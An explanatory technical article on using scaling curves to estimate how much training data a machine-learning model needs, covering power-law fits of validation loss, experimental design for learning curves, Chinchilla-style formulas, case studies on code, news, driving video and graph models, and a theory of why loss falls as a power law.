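# Estimating Data Needs from Scaling Curves: How Validation Loss Falls with Dataset Size

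## Validation loss, unique samples and the power law

A scaling curve can be used to predict how far a machine-learning model's loss, the measure of its error, would fall with more training data. A team that has D training samples and a model whose loss is too high can use the curve to estimate how many more samples to collect. New samples can be the expensive part of a project. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) gives the examples of physics models, where each sample requires running a costly equation solver, and medical imaging, where an expert has to label each sample.

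The usual way to estimate data needs is to train on portions of the existing data, say an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of it, and record the validation loss each time. The next step is to fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger datasets. This can work because, for many kinds of neural network, the loss falls smoothly as the dataset grows. But a curve that fits four points well can still be far off at a larger size.

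### What the loss measures

A model here is a function with a large number, N, of adjustable values called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step so that the model's predictions come closer to the right answers on the training samples. A large network can memorise those samples, so its error on them is a poor guide to its error on new ones. Developers therefore keep some samples out of training. The validation loss is the model's average prediction error on these held-out samples.

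The way to score a single prediction depends on the task. When the model chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, such as image categories or the next word of a text, the usual score is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right outcome. If a model gives the right answers for three held-out images probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, the scores are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39, and the validation loss is their average, 0.77. A probability of 1 for the right answer gives a score of 0, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over all K outcomes and scores ln K, which Bryant and Liu use as the upper limit of their curve. This is about 2.30 for ten image classes and 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces.

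When the model predicts a quantity, the loss is usually the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predictions and the true values. For example, predictions of 3, 5.5 and 8 against true values of 2, 5 and 10 are off by 1, 0.5 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 0.25 + 4) / 3 = 1.75. The loss is in squared units of the target, so this number is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model predicts metres or degrees.

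### Unique samples, repeats and two kinds of curve

A sample is one training example, such as a labeled image or a recorded demonstration. For a language model, it is usually one token (a word or a piece of a word). D is the number of unique samples, and T is the number of samples seen during training, including repeats. If a network goes through 10,000 images 30 times, D is 10,000, T is 300,000, and the number of epochs, T divided by D, is 30. Training for more epochs takes only more computer time, whereas increasing D requires data that the team does not have yet.

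Researchers working on large language models could long ignore the difference because developers typically made a single pass over a huge text collection, so T equalled D. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect that to change as computing power grows faster than the supply of text. They write U for unique tokens and D for all tokens processed, whereas Bryant and Liu use D for unique tokens, as do the formulas below.

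A training curve plots the validation loss of one run against training steps. A learning curve plots validation loss against dataset size, and each point comes from a separate model trained from scratch. The two plots look alike, and Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, warn that many researchers use "learning curve" for both. Confusing them can mislead anyone deciding whether to collect more data, because a flat training curve shows only that more steps on the same samples no longer help. The same model might still improve a great deal with twice the data.

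Viering and Loog define the learning curve as an average over many possible training sets of each size, because a single random subset can be unusually lucky or unlucky. In practice, a team has a handful of runs. For each run, Bryant and Liu take the lowest validation loss during training, not the last value, because the loss can rise again once a large network starts to memorise a small dataset.

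### The standard curve

The formula that most of this literature starts from is a power law plus a constant:

L(D) = E + B·D^(−β)

L(D) is the validation loss the model reaches with D unique samples, and E is the loss floor, which remains however much data the team adds. For text, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the preceding text rarely determines the next word completely, so even an ideal model cannot bring the loss to zero. The difference, L − E, is the reducible loss, a term Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* for the power-law part of their curves.

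E means something slightly different in theory and in practice. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), a theory paper, defines it as the irreducible entropy of the data, which no choice of model can change, and relates the reducible loss to E exactly as given above. A team that trains models of one size will usually find a higher floor, because a small network cannot represent everything in the data. The Chinchilla law for language models accounts for this with an extra term for model size N, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and estimated E at 1.35, A at 205 and α at 0.283. With these constants, the model-size term is about 1.95 for the smallest model and 0.67 for the largest, so unlimited fresh text would bring their losses down to about 3.30 and 2.02. When a curve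 is fitted to D alone, the fitted E includes this term, so a high floor can be a sign that the model is too small.

B sets the scale of the reducible loss. Formally, it is the reducible loss at D = 1, but this interpretation is unrealistic because the formula breaks down for tiny datasets. As D shrinks, the predicted loss grows without limit, while a real model's loss levels off near that of uninformed guessing. B also depends on the unit used to count data, so switching from documents to tokens changes B. The exponent β stays the same if the average document length stays constant.

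β is the number that decides how much new data is worth. Doubling D multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−β). With β = 0.5 each doubling removes 29 percent of it, and with β = 0.1 only 7 percent. Solving the formula for D turns a target loss into a number of samples, and small errors in β or E can then grow into large errors in the answer.

Taking logarithms of the reducible loss gives log(L − E) = log B − β·log D, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −β. The 2026 theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the same line, and cautions that its slope can differ from one regime to another, so that the law is a local description of the data and no theorem. The total loss does not form a straight line, as an invented curve with E = 0.5, B = 20 and β = 0.5 shows:

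| Unique samples D | Total loss L | log₁₀ L | Reducible loss L − E | log₁₀(L − E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.500 | 0.398 | 2.000 | 0.301 |
| 1,000 | 1.132 | 0.054 | 0.632 | −0.199 |
| 10,000 | 0.700 | −0.155 | 0.200 | −0.699 |
| 100,000 | 0.563 | −0.249 | 0.063 | −1.199 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.520 | −0.284 | 0.020 | −1.699 |

In the last column, every tenfold increase in D lowers the logarithm by exactly 0.5, which is β. In the third column the drops are 0.344, 0.209, 0.094 and 0.035, so the curve flattens as the floor makes up more of the loss. The slope of the total loss on these axes is −β·(L − E)/L, where (L − E)/L is the reducible share of the loss. Fitting a straight line to the total loss therefore underestimates β, and the error grows as the model approaches its floor.

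The plot requires a value for E, which no one can measure directly. If the guess is too low, the points still flatten out to the right, and if it is too high, they drop sharply. With a guess of 0.51 instead of 0.50, the reducible loss at a million samples would appear to be 0.01, half its real value. Henighan and colleagues could estimate floors for images and video, but they could not get a meaningful value for language even with the largest models of 2020.

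### From decision trees to language models

The idea is older than deep learning. Viering and Loog trace the extrapolation of fitted power laws back to Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), who wanted to predict in *Learning Curves* whether a classifier was worth training on a large database without doing the full run. Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, trained C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on training sets of different sizes from a public collection of datasets and fitted power laws to the error rates. They projected the error at larger sizes and proposed using such projections to estimate how much data is needed to reach an acceptable error and whether collecting more is worth the cost. Their formula assumed that error would approach zero with enough data. Viering and Loog find it surprising that it still beat the other candidate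 curves on 12 of 14 datasets, since some error nearly always remains on hard real-world problems.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, brought the question to deep neural networks on a much larger scale, using roughly 50 years of processor time. They shuffled each training set, cut it into portions that roughly doubled in size over two to three orders of magnitude, and scored every model on one fixed validation set. At each size they searched for the model that did best. Power laws appeared in all four fields they tried:

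| Field | Measure of error | Exponent β |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, words | cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| Language modelling, characters | cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| Machine translation | error per token | 0.128 |
| Speech recognition | error per character | 0.299 |
| Image classification | cross-entropy | 0.35 |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so these were low, and explaining the gap became a research question. Changes to the model had little effect on the slope. Language models with four layers did about 1.5 percent worse than models with two, but improved at the same rate as the data grew. In the formula, the network's design changed B and the task determined β. The exponent also depended on the metric. For the same image classifiers, Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of 0.31 when they counted wrong first guesses and 0.49 when they counted an answer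 as wrong only if it was missing from the top five, so an exponent measured with one metric can't be used for another.

Hestness and colleagues also described where the power law stops holding. With fewer than about 25 images per class, their image classifiers did no better than random guessing, so error stayed flat as the dataset grew. They expected error to level off again on very large datasets, at the minimum that no model can go below, which includes error from wrong labels. They had reached this second plateau only on toy problems.

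Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made the method standard for language models with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, on subsets of a web-text collection and stopped each run when the held-out loss no longer fell. Dataset sizes in the study ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The fitted loss was L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095, where D_c is a constant of about 5.4 × 10^13 tokens. A second fit that included model size gave an exponent of 0.103. With an exponent of 0.095, each doubling of the text cuts the loss by about 6 percent.

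The formula has no E, so the 6 percent applies to the whole loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening at the upper end, although they noted that the loss must level off eventually. Much of the gap between their exponent of 0.095 and the 0.435 that Qin and colleagues obtained with a floor arises because the 0.435 applies only to the loss above the floor. With the constants of Qin and colleagues, a 600-million-parameter model trained once through 10 billion tokens has a loss of about 2.76, of which more data could remove 0.74. The slope of its total loss at that point is 0.435 × 0.74/2.76, or about 0.12, not far from 0.095. The comparison is rough, since the texts and training recipes differ. The two formulas nearly agree about the next doubling of the data (a 7 percent drop against 6) but diverge over larger increases, because one levels off at 2.02 and the other keeps falling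 towards zero.

Viering and Loog are cautious about both of these deep-learning results because neither group tested its power law statistically against other curve shapes. They consider the power law only a good candidate, and their survey includes decision-tree studies in which a logarithmic or an exponential curve fitted better. A team with a few runs and a budget to set therefore has reason to fit more than one curve.

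In their fits, Kaplan and colleagues and Hestness and colleagues also assume that a model's loss depends on the amount of data and, at most, the model's size. Papers from 2026, including those by Bryant and Liu, Lovelace and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues, fit data, repetition and model size together, so a team can compare the value of new samples with that of more passes over the old ones.

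## Measuring loss at several dataset sizes and checking that data is the limit

To fit a scaling curve, a team trains one model at each dataset size and records the lowest validation loss each model reaches. Small choices in how the team sets up these runs can make the curve look steeper or flatter than it is, which skews the estimate of how much data to collect. Even an accurate curve can mislead the team if the model is too small or the runs are too short, because more data fixes neither problem.

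### Choosing the subsets

The usual way to make datasets of several sizes is to shuffle the full training set once and take longer and longer pieces from the start, so that each subset contains all the smaller ones. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, built 13 datasets this way, from 2 billion to 128 billion tokens of code, and trained nine sizes of language model on each. Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, did the same with news articles, doubling the dataset ten times from 128 to 131,072 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

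Without the shuffle, a small subset may not represent the full dataset. The news articles date from 2016 to 2020, so if the files were in date order, the first eighth would hold only the earliest articles. Adding the rest would bring in new topics as well as more text, and the loss would fall faster than it would from more text of the same kind. Wiegand and colleagues checked their subsets by comparing how often each token occurs in a subset and in the full dataset. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. It was below 0.003 for subsets of 4,096 sequences or more, but subsets of 128 and 256 sequences differed measurably from the full dataset.

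Nesting the subsets, so that each larger one contains the smaller ones, removes another source of error. If the team drew each subset separately, the difference in loss between two neighbouring sizes would also include chance variation from both samples.

The dataset sizes should grow by a constant factor, because a power law predicts the same proportional drop in reducible loss for every doubling. A team with 80,000 samples that trains on 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 covers three doublings in four runs. Covering the same range in steps of 10,000 would take eight runs, five of them within the last doubling. Doubling also limits the total compute, since with a fixed number of epochs each run needs about half as much as the next larger one. In Wiegand and colleagues' experiments, the ten smaller runs took about 125 hours in total on one graphics processor, and the largest took 124.

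The smallest subset should be large enough for the model to do clearly better than guessing. Bryant and Liu point out that near the loss of uninformed guessing, very different conditions produce almost the same loss, so points there do little to constrain the curve.

### Validation samples and duplicates

The team should score every model on the same held-out samples. Otherwise an easier validation set at one dataset size could be mistaken for an effect of dataset size. The validation set also has to be large enough to show the differences in loss between dataset sizes. If the scores of single samples have a standard deviation of 1 nat, their average has a standard error of about 0.03 nats over 1,000 samples and about 0.007 over 20,000, the number of sequences that Wiegand and colleagues held out. Part of this error cancels when the team compares two models, because both are scored on the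 same samples.

Validation samples that also appear in the training data measure memorization instead of prediction. They also distort the shape of the loss curve, because larger training subsets contain more of the copied samples. Part of the fall in loss then comes from the copies, which makes new data look more valuable than it is. Luo and colleagues took their validation set of 6.3 million tokens from a company's private code and searched the public training code for exact and near copies. Their curve therefore measures how well public code prepares a model for one company's code, which may differ from how well it prepares a model for other public code.

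Data cut from long recordings often contains near copies. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, trained video generators on 2.5-second clips from car cameras. They assigned whole trips to either training or validation, since two clips from the same minute of driving can be almost identical.

Duplicates in the training data make D too large, and the error grows with subset size. Suppose a pool of 100,000 items contains every sample exactly twice. A random eighth of the pool, 12,500 items, holds about 11,700 distinct samples, because both copies of a sample rarely land in it. Half the pool holds about 37,500 distinct samples, and the full pool holds 50,000. Going from half the pool to all of it would double D but add only a third more distinct samples. The curve would flatten too early and understate how much new data could help.

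Two other counting errors are easy to miss. The first is counting padding, the empty positions that fill up short texts. Wiegand and colleagues count their full dataset as 134 million tokens, but about 28 percent of the positions are padding, which leaves about 97 million tokens of text. Because this share is similar at every dataset size, counting padding changes B but not β. The second error is counting tokens the model never saw because the run ended before one full pass through the dataset. Bryant and Liu had language-model runs that stopped after 25 million tokens of a 500-million-token dataset, and for such runs they set D equal to T.

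### Seeds, checkpoints and training settings

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It determines the model's initial parameters, the order of the samples and, in this procedure, which samples go into the small subsets. With a single seed, an unusually low loss at the smallest size can change the slope of the fitted line, because that point is at one end.

Wiegand and colleagues repeated ten of their sizes with five seeds. After one epoch, the loss was 11.24 ± 0.07 (standard deviation) with 128 sequences, 9.71 ± 0.10 with 256 and 6.34 ± 0.03 with 65,536. They cited this to justify using one seed in the main experiments. This is limited evidence, because the measurements come from the first of 150 epochs, and at the sizes in between, the standard deviation ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 without falling steadily. Loss can also vary between repeats of large runs.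 Bryant and Liu reanalysed an earlier collection of language-model runs in which 18 conditions had repeats. The typical spread was 0.027 nats, but in three conditions it was between 0.17 and 0.36, which is larger than the improvement expected from many doublings of the data.

Repeating the runs at small dataset sizes takes relatively little compute. With a fixed number of epochs, five runs on an eighth of the data use about five eighths as much compute as one full run. Each repeat should draw its subset from a new shuffle, since otherwise all five models train on the same samples, which may be unrepresentative.

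For each run, the team takes the lowest validation loss among its checkpoints, the copies of the model saved and scored during training. Using the last checkpoint instead would overstate the loss at small dataset sizes, where memorisation starts early, and make the curve too steep. The team has to score checkpoints often enough to catch the minimum. Wiegand and colleagues scored their models after each of the first 20 epochs and after every tenth epoch from then on.

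Checkpoints from the middle of a run are not always comparable with finished runs. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and most recipes lower it towards the end, which reduces the loss. A checkpoint saved before the learning rate is lowered therefore has a higher loss than a model from a run planned to stop at that point. To account for this, in three of their four experiments Bryant and Liu branched several shorter runs off one long run, lowered the learning rate over the last fifth of each branch, and recorded only the final losses.

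The best learning rate can also change with the amount of data. If a team tunes its settings only on the full dataset, its runs on smaller datasets do worse than they could, which again makes the curve too steep. Instead of searching for settings, Luo and colleagues used a published rule to calculate the learning rate and the number of samples per step from N and D.

### Fixed epochs and fixed steps

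The team also has to decide whether to train on each subset for the same number of epochs or the same number of steps, since these test different things. Wiegand and colleagues did both with a very small language model. It had one attention layer, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, and no feed-forward layer, the part that normally holds most of a transformer's parameters. The tables that convert tokens to numbers and back came from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and stayed frozen, so training could change only 2.36 million of the 79.6 million parameters.

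With 150 epochs and 16 sequences per step, the smallest subset got 1,200 steps and the largest 1.2 million. Training grew in proportion to the data, so the drop in loss reflects both. Fixing the number of epochs shows what a team would gain by collecting more data and training proportionally longer. If the number of steps is fixed instead, larger datasets are repeated fewer times, and the results show whether new samples would help a team whose computing budget can't grow. In the fixed-step runs, accuracy rose with subset size at first and then levelled off, with no consistent gain from the largest subsets.

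Neither design guarantees a learning curve as defined earlier, because that requires the best loss the model can reach at each size. With too few epochs, the small subsets get too few steps and the curve is too steep. With too few steps, every model stops too early, dataset size hardly matters, and the curve is too flat. If a run reached its lowest loss at the last checkpoint, the loss was probably still falling and the run was too short.

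Wiegand and colleagues' best-known result comes from the fixed-epoch runs. They estimate that the model needs about 30 percent of the data to reach about 90 percent of the accuracy it gets with the full set. It needs an estimated 7 percent of the data to reach 80 percent of that accuracy, and 56 percent to reach 95 percent. For the 90 percent level, the nearest subset they trained on had 32,768 sequences, exactly a quarter of the full set.

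This figure is easy to misuse. It is based on accuracy, the share of tokens the model guesses correctly, so it can't be used to fit a loss curve. It also depends on the largest dataset in the study. Any curve that flattens reaches 90 percent of its final height before the largest size, and if the researchers had stopped at 32,768 sequences, reaching 90 percent of the final accuracy would have taken fewer samples.

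### Whether the data or the small model caused the flattening

Wiegand and colleagues attribute the flattening mainly to the data and to the limited training, and rule out a lack of model capacity. Their argument uses a formula from Kaplan and colleagues in which the loss depends on both model size and dataset size:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

The constants are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. If N goes to infinity, the formula gives the loss that the data alone would allow, and if D goes to infinity, it gives the loss that the model alone would allow. The researchers entered N as 40 million. But 38.6 million of these parameters belong to the frozen output layer, which training could not change. The answer flips if N includes only the trainable parameters:

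| Parameters counted as N | Predicted loss | With unlimited data | With an unlimited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 3.46 | 2.96 | 3.37 |
| 2.36 million | 3.81 | 3.67 | 3.37 |

With 40 million parameters, unlimited data would lower the loss by 0.50, while unlimited model size would lower it by only 0.09. With 2.36 million parameters, the reductions are 0.14 and 0.44, so model size is the main limit. Neither parameter count is quite right, because the frozen layers still contain what GPT-2 learned, and Kaplan and colleagues fitted the formula to transformers that had all their layers trained.

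The ratio of data to parameters also suggests that the limit is the model's small size. A common rule of thumb for language models is 20 training tokens per parameter, which would be 47 million tokens for 2.36 million parameters. The full dataset has almost three times as many. The researchers' other explanation, that the larger subsets got too little training, seems unlikely because the largest subset got a thousand times as many steps as the smallest. The small model is therefore the more likely cause, but the study can't confirm this because it used only one model size. Training a model with several times as many parameters on the three largest subsets would show whether the curve still flattens at the same point.

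### Comparing the value of data and model size

A team that has trained several model sizes can use the Chinchilla form introduced earlier, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β (Hoffmann et al., 2022), to compare the limits set by model size and dataset size. Doubling the model size N lowers the loss by (1 − 2^(−α)) · A/N^α, and doubling the dataset size D lowers it by (1 − 2^(−β)) · B/D^β. Comparing these two amounts shows which doubling would lower the loss more.

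From their 117 runs, Luo and colleagues estimated E = 0.219, A = 534, α = 0.485, B = 76.1 and β = 0.298. The table applies these values to the corners of their experiment:

| Parameters N | Tokens D | Size term | Data term | Gain from doubling N | Gain from doubling D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion | 2 billion | 0.050 | 0.128 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 billion | 128 billion | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
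| 3.2 billion | 2 billion | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| 3.2 billion | 128 billion | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

For the largest model, doubling the data helps more than doubling the model across the whole range of dataset sizes. For the smallest model, this is true only up to about 11 billion tokens. Model size can therefore become the limit as the dataset grows, and a team planning to collect ten times as much data should check whether its current model could still make use of it.

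Luo and colleagues also tested the balance directly by training three models with the same amount of computing but with 20, 150 and 424 training tokens per parameter. The losses were 0.2568, 0.2538 and 0.2585. They differ by only about 1 to 2 percent, and each comes from a single run, but they support the fit's result that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a code model too little data. The researchers think this is because code is repetitive, so a model has to train on a lot of it to get new information.

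Each model went through its data exactly once, so T always equaled D, and the data term combines the effects of more code and more training. The fit can't show whether a second pass over the same code would have worked as well as new code.

### Separating unique samples from training length

Bryant and Liu designed their formula to tell the two apart:

L(N, D, T) = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

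L₀ is the loss of uninformed guessing, and h adds up everything that keeps the model from its best possible loss. If h is 0, the loss equals the floor E. If h is 1, the loss is halfway between E and L₀. As h grows, the loss approaches L₀ but never exceeds it, whereas the Chinchilla form has no upper limit on the loss.

The term a/N^α is the loss from a model that is too small, and neither more data nor more training reduces it. The term b/T^β is the loss from too little training, and it shrinks with every sample the model sees, new or repeated. The term c·N^γ/D^δ is the loss from too few unique samples, and repeating samples does not reduce it. This term grows with N because a larger model can memorise more peculiarities in a small dataset. In this formula, β is the exponent on T, and δ is the exponent on D, the number of unique samples. The formula reduces to the Chinchilla form when T equals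 D, h is small, and the third term is negligible.

Bryant and Liu fitted the formula to several kinds of model. Their constants make it possible to calculate what doubling each resource would do from a point in the middle of each experiment:

| Task | Starting loss | Double N | Double T | Double D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: sorting photos into 100 classes | 2.23 | 2.27 | 2.21 | 1.61 |
| TinyStories: predicting the text of simple stories | 2.45 | 2.35 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

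The image model has about 980,000 parameters and was trained on 6,300 photos, roughly 270 times each. It is clearly data-limited, since more training barely helps and a larger model does slightly worse. The story model has 3.2 million parameters and was trained on 2.2 million tokens, about 25 times each. It has no single limit, since doubling any one resource lowers the loss by 0.10 to 0.13. These results depend on the starting points, so they don't show that image models in general are more limited by data than language models.

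A team can run the same test without fitting eight constants. Starting from its largest dataset, it changes one quantity at a time:

- **T:** Train the same model for longer on the same samples. If the lowest validation loss drops, the earlier runs were too short, and the team should repeat the learning curve with more training.
- **N:** Train a larger model on the same samples, up to its own best checkpoint. If the loss drops clearly, at least part of the floor in the learning curve comes from the model.
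- **D:** Train the original model on half the samples with the same T. If the loss rises clearly while the other two changes did little, the model is data-limited.

Comparing the loss with that at half the data measures the gain from the last doubling, and the next doubling will bring less. On a power law, the gain from each doubling is 2^(−β) times the previous one. If going from 20,000 to 40,000 samples lowered the loss by 0.10 and β is 0.3, going to 80,000 will lower it by about another 0.08.

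Fitting the whole formula takes more runs. The team estimates the effect of model size by varying N while D and T are large, and the effect of training length by varying T while N and D are large. Estimating the effect of unique samples takes two sets of runs, one that varies D at a fixed N and one that varies N at a fixed D. The floor E is the hardest to estimate because N, D and T must all be large at once. For the story model, Bryant and Liu trained 30 combinations of N and D and measured 300 losses, which took about 98 hours on a single graphics processor.

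If T equals D in every run, no number of runs can separate the effect of training length from the effect of unique samples. When Bryant and Liu fitted their formula to DeepMind's original 245 Chinchilla results, the plausible values for the exponent of T ranged from 0.1 to 5.1, and the range for the exponent of D was almost as wide.

### A negative case: driving video

Besnier and colleagues applied the test for D to a dataset that is expensive to collect, 5,500 hours of driving footage from 28 countries, which gave about 6.3 million training clips. Their models learn to turn random noise into video. The model receives a mixture of a real clip and noise and predicts the direction from the noise to the clip. The loss is the mean squared error of this prediction. Their paper uses D for the number of samples seen, which is written T here.

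They took a model with 135 million parameters, kept the number of samples seen fixed, and cut the footage in stages from 5,500 hours to 5.5. At 12.5 million samples seen, going from 5,500 hours to 55 raised the loss by only about 4 percent, from 0.0939 to 0.0980, although the model saw each clip about 200 times. The loss rose sharply only at 5.5 hours, where the model saw each clip about 2,000 times.

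Model size and the number of samples seen mattered more than the amount of footage. At 10 million samples seen, going from 135 million to 296 million parameters lowered the loss from 0.0967 to 0.0909, a larger drop than a hundredfold increase in footage produced. The fitted training curve for the 135-million-parameter model implies that going from 10 million to 20 million samples seen would lower the loss by another 0.002, half the drop from the hundredfold increase in footage. A team in this position would gain little from collecting more footage.

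Besnier and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that repeats work well here because each pass mixes the clip with new noise, so the model never gets exactly the same input twice. They expect new footage to matter again for larger models that train for longer, but they ran the test only on the 135-million-parameter model. The validation clips come from the same mix of countries as the training clips, so footage from new places might still help.

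### A data-limited case: graph models

Bechler-Speicher, Gottlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models*, found the opposite for large models at Meta. Their data is a graph, a network of items joined by links, with about 50 billion items and links from finance, security, social networks and other areas. The model learns to predict whether two items are linked. D is the number of different links it trains on, so repeated passes do not increase D. They trained nine model sizes, from 1 million to 4 billion parameters, on eight dataset sizes, from 300,000 to 1 billion links. They scored each model on about 6 million links from a part of the graph with no connection to the training data.

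Their formula has the Chinchilla shape, with a size term of (21,000/N)^0.703 and a data term of (4.7/D)^0.188. With a billion links, the data term is about 0.027. The size term is 0.066 for a model with 1 million parameters, 0.013 for one with 10 million, and 0.0002 for one with 4 billion. The smallest model is therefore limited by its size, and doubling its parameters would lower the loss about eight times as much as doubling the data. For the largest model, adding parameters would barely lower the loss, because nearly all the reducible loss comes from the data term.

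A hundredfold cut in data, like the one in the driving study, would raise the data term for these models from 0.027 to 0.065. But the low exponent also means the team would need about 40 times as many links to halve the data term.

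## Why loss falls as a power law, and when it falls exponentially

Once a team knows that data is the limit, its forecast depends on the shape of the curve. The reducible loss shrinks by the same fraction with each doubling of the dataset on a power law, but with each fixed amount of added data on an exponential curve, so an exponential curve gets close to its floor much sooner. Several theories explain these shapes and help a team judge which one to expect, but they rarely give the exponent in advance.

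### A learner that only memorises

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest learner whose error can fall as a power law. In his toy model, each training sample is a feature with a label, such as a word and its grammatical category. The learner stores every pair but never generalises from one feature to another, so it makes an error only when it meets a new feature.

Suppose feature i turns up with probability θ_i. The chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − θ_i)^n. The learner gets the next sample wrong if that sample is feature i and feature i has not come up before, which happens with probability θ_i(1 − θ_i)^n. Adding this up over all features gives the expected error, with n in the role of D:

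error(n) = Σ θ_i(1 − θ_i)^n

With only two features, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the expected error after ten samples is 0.9 × 0.1^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10, or about 0.035. Nearly all of this error comes from the rare feature.

If all m features are equally common, every θ_i is 1/m. The sum then has m identical terms and equals m × (1/m) × (1 − 1/m)^n = (1 − 1/m)^n. Because ln(1 − x) is close to −x for small x, this is about e^(−n/m), an exponential. With 100 features, every 69 additional samples halve the error, however many samples the learner already has.

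Real features are rarely equally common. In many datasets, the frequency of the i-th most common item falls roughly as a power of i (Zipf's law). Let the i-th most common feature have probability θ_i = c·i^(−(α+1)), where c makes the probabilities add up to 1 and α sets how quickly they fall. (This α is not the exponent on model size in the Chinchilla law.) After n samples, the learner has probably seen the features with θ_i well above 1/n and missed those well below it. The border is where θ_i = 1/n, at rank i = (cn)^(1/(α+1)). The error is roughly the combined probability of all features beyond that rank, which is about (c/α)·i^(−α). Substituting the border rank gives an error proportional to n^(−α/(α+1)), a power law.

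Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, gives a more exact derivation that also yields the constant in front. With a = α + 1, it has three steps:

1. Replace (1 − θ)^n by e^(−nθ) and the sum by an integral over rank x, which gives ∫ c·x^(−a)·e^(−nc·x^(−a)) dx.
2. Substitute u = nc·x^(−a). The factor c·x^(−a) becomes u/n, and dx becomes −(1/a)·(nc)^(1/a)·u^(−1/a−1) du.
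3. Move everything that does not depend on u out of the integral. What remains inside is ∫ u^(−1/a)·e^(−u) du, a fixed number written Γ(1 − 1/a).

The result is error(n) ≈ (c^(1/a)/a)·Γ(1 − 1/a)·n^(−α/(α+1)). For α = 1, the frequencies fall as 1/i², c is 6/π² or about 0.608, and the error is about 0.691/√n. The table compares this case with 100 equally common features:

| Samples n | Error, 100 equally common features | Error, frequencies falling as 1/i² |
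|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.069 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.049 |
| 400 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| 800 | 0.0003 | 0.024 |

The learner with unequal frequencies starts with much lower error because its three most common features make up 83 percent of all samples. It then falls behind because there is always another rare feature it has not seen. Halving its error takes four times as much data, whatever the dataset size.

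Both columns use the same learner and differ only in the data. Novikov therefore argues that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects how often different situations occur, and only secondarily how the learner works. However, the cause cannot be inferred from a measured power law alone. In Hutter's sum, each feature contributes an exponential with its own speed, and many such exponentials add up to a power law. Novikov shows that other mixtures, such as parts of a network that learn at different speeds, produce the same shape.

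### When an exponential curve is realistic

The exponential result depends on conditions that a validation loss seldom meets. Hutter calls it an artifact of noise-free labels and of scoring each answer as right or wrong. If the labels of the 100 equally common features are instead wrong 10 percent of the time, the learner has to estimate an average label for each feature from about n/100 samples. The squared error is the variance of the labels, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, divided by the number of samples per feature, or about 9/n. At 800 samples this is roughly 0.01, much larger than the exponential part. Hutter finds the same 1/n behaviour for cross-entropy. When labels are noisy, neither squared error nor cross-entropy can fall faster than 1/n, so a fitted exponent well above 1 often means that the estimated floor is too high.

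Even if the frequencies θ_i fall exponentially with rank, the error in Hutter's model falls only as 1/n, not exponentially. In general, the model produces some kind of power law whenever the number of possible features is infinite.

When the list of features is finite, the learning curve can follow a power law at first and an exponential later. Hutter took the first 20,469 words of a book and calculated the learning curve for any task that assigns each word to a class. A power law fits the curve reasonably well at moderate dataset sizes, but at larger sizes the error falls faster than the fitted law because the learner has seen nearly all the words.

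According to Novikov, exponential curves also occur when a clear gap separates the classes, or when the learner chooses its own samples so that each one removes a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty. A power law is the better default for a team that collects random samples and measures cross-entropy or squared error. An exponential is more plausible for the error rate on a closed set of cases with clean labels. When β·ln D is small, D^(−β) is close to 1 − β·ln D, so a power law with a very small exponent is hard to distinguish from the log-linear curve reported for some robot-learning tasks.

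### Two regimes in neural networks

Hutter's learner cannot generalise, which is the main thing neural networks do. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) starts from networks that fit smooth functions and derives different exponents depending on whether the model is small or large relative to the data.

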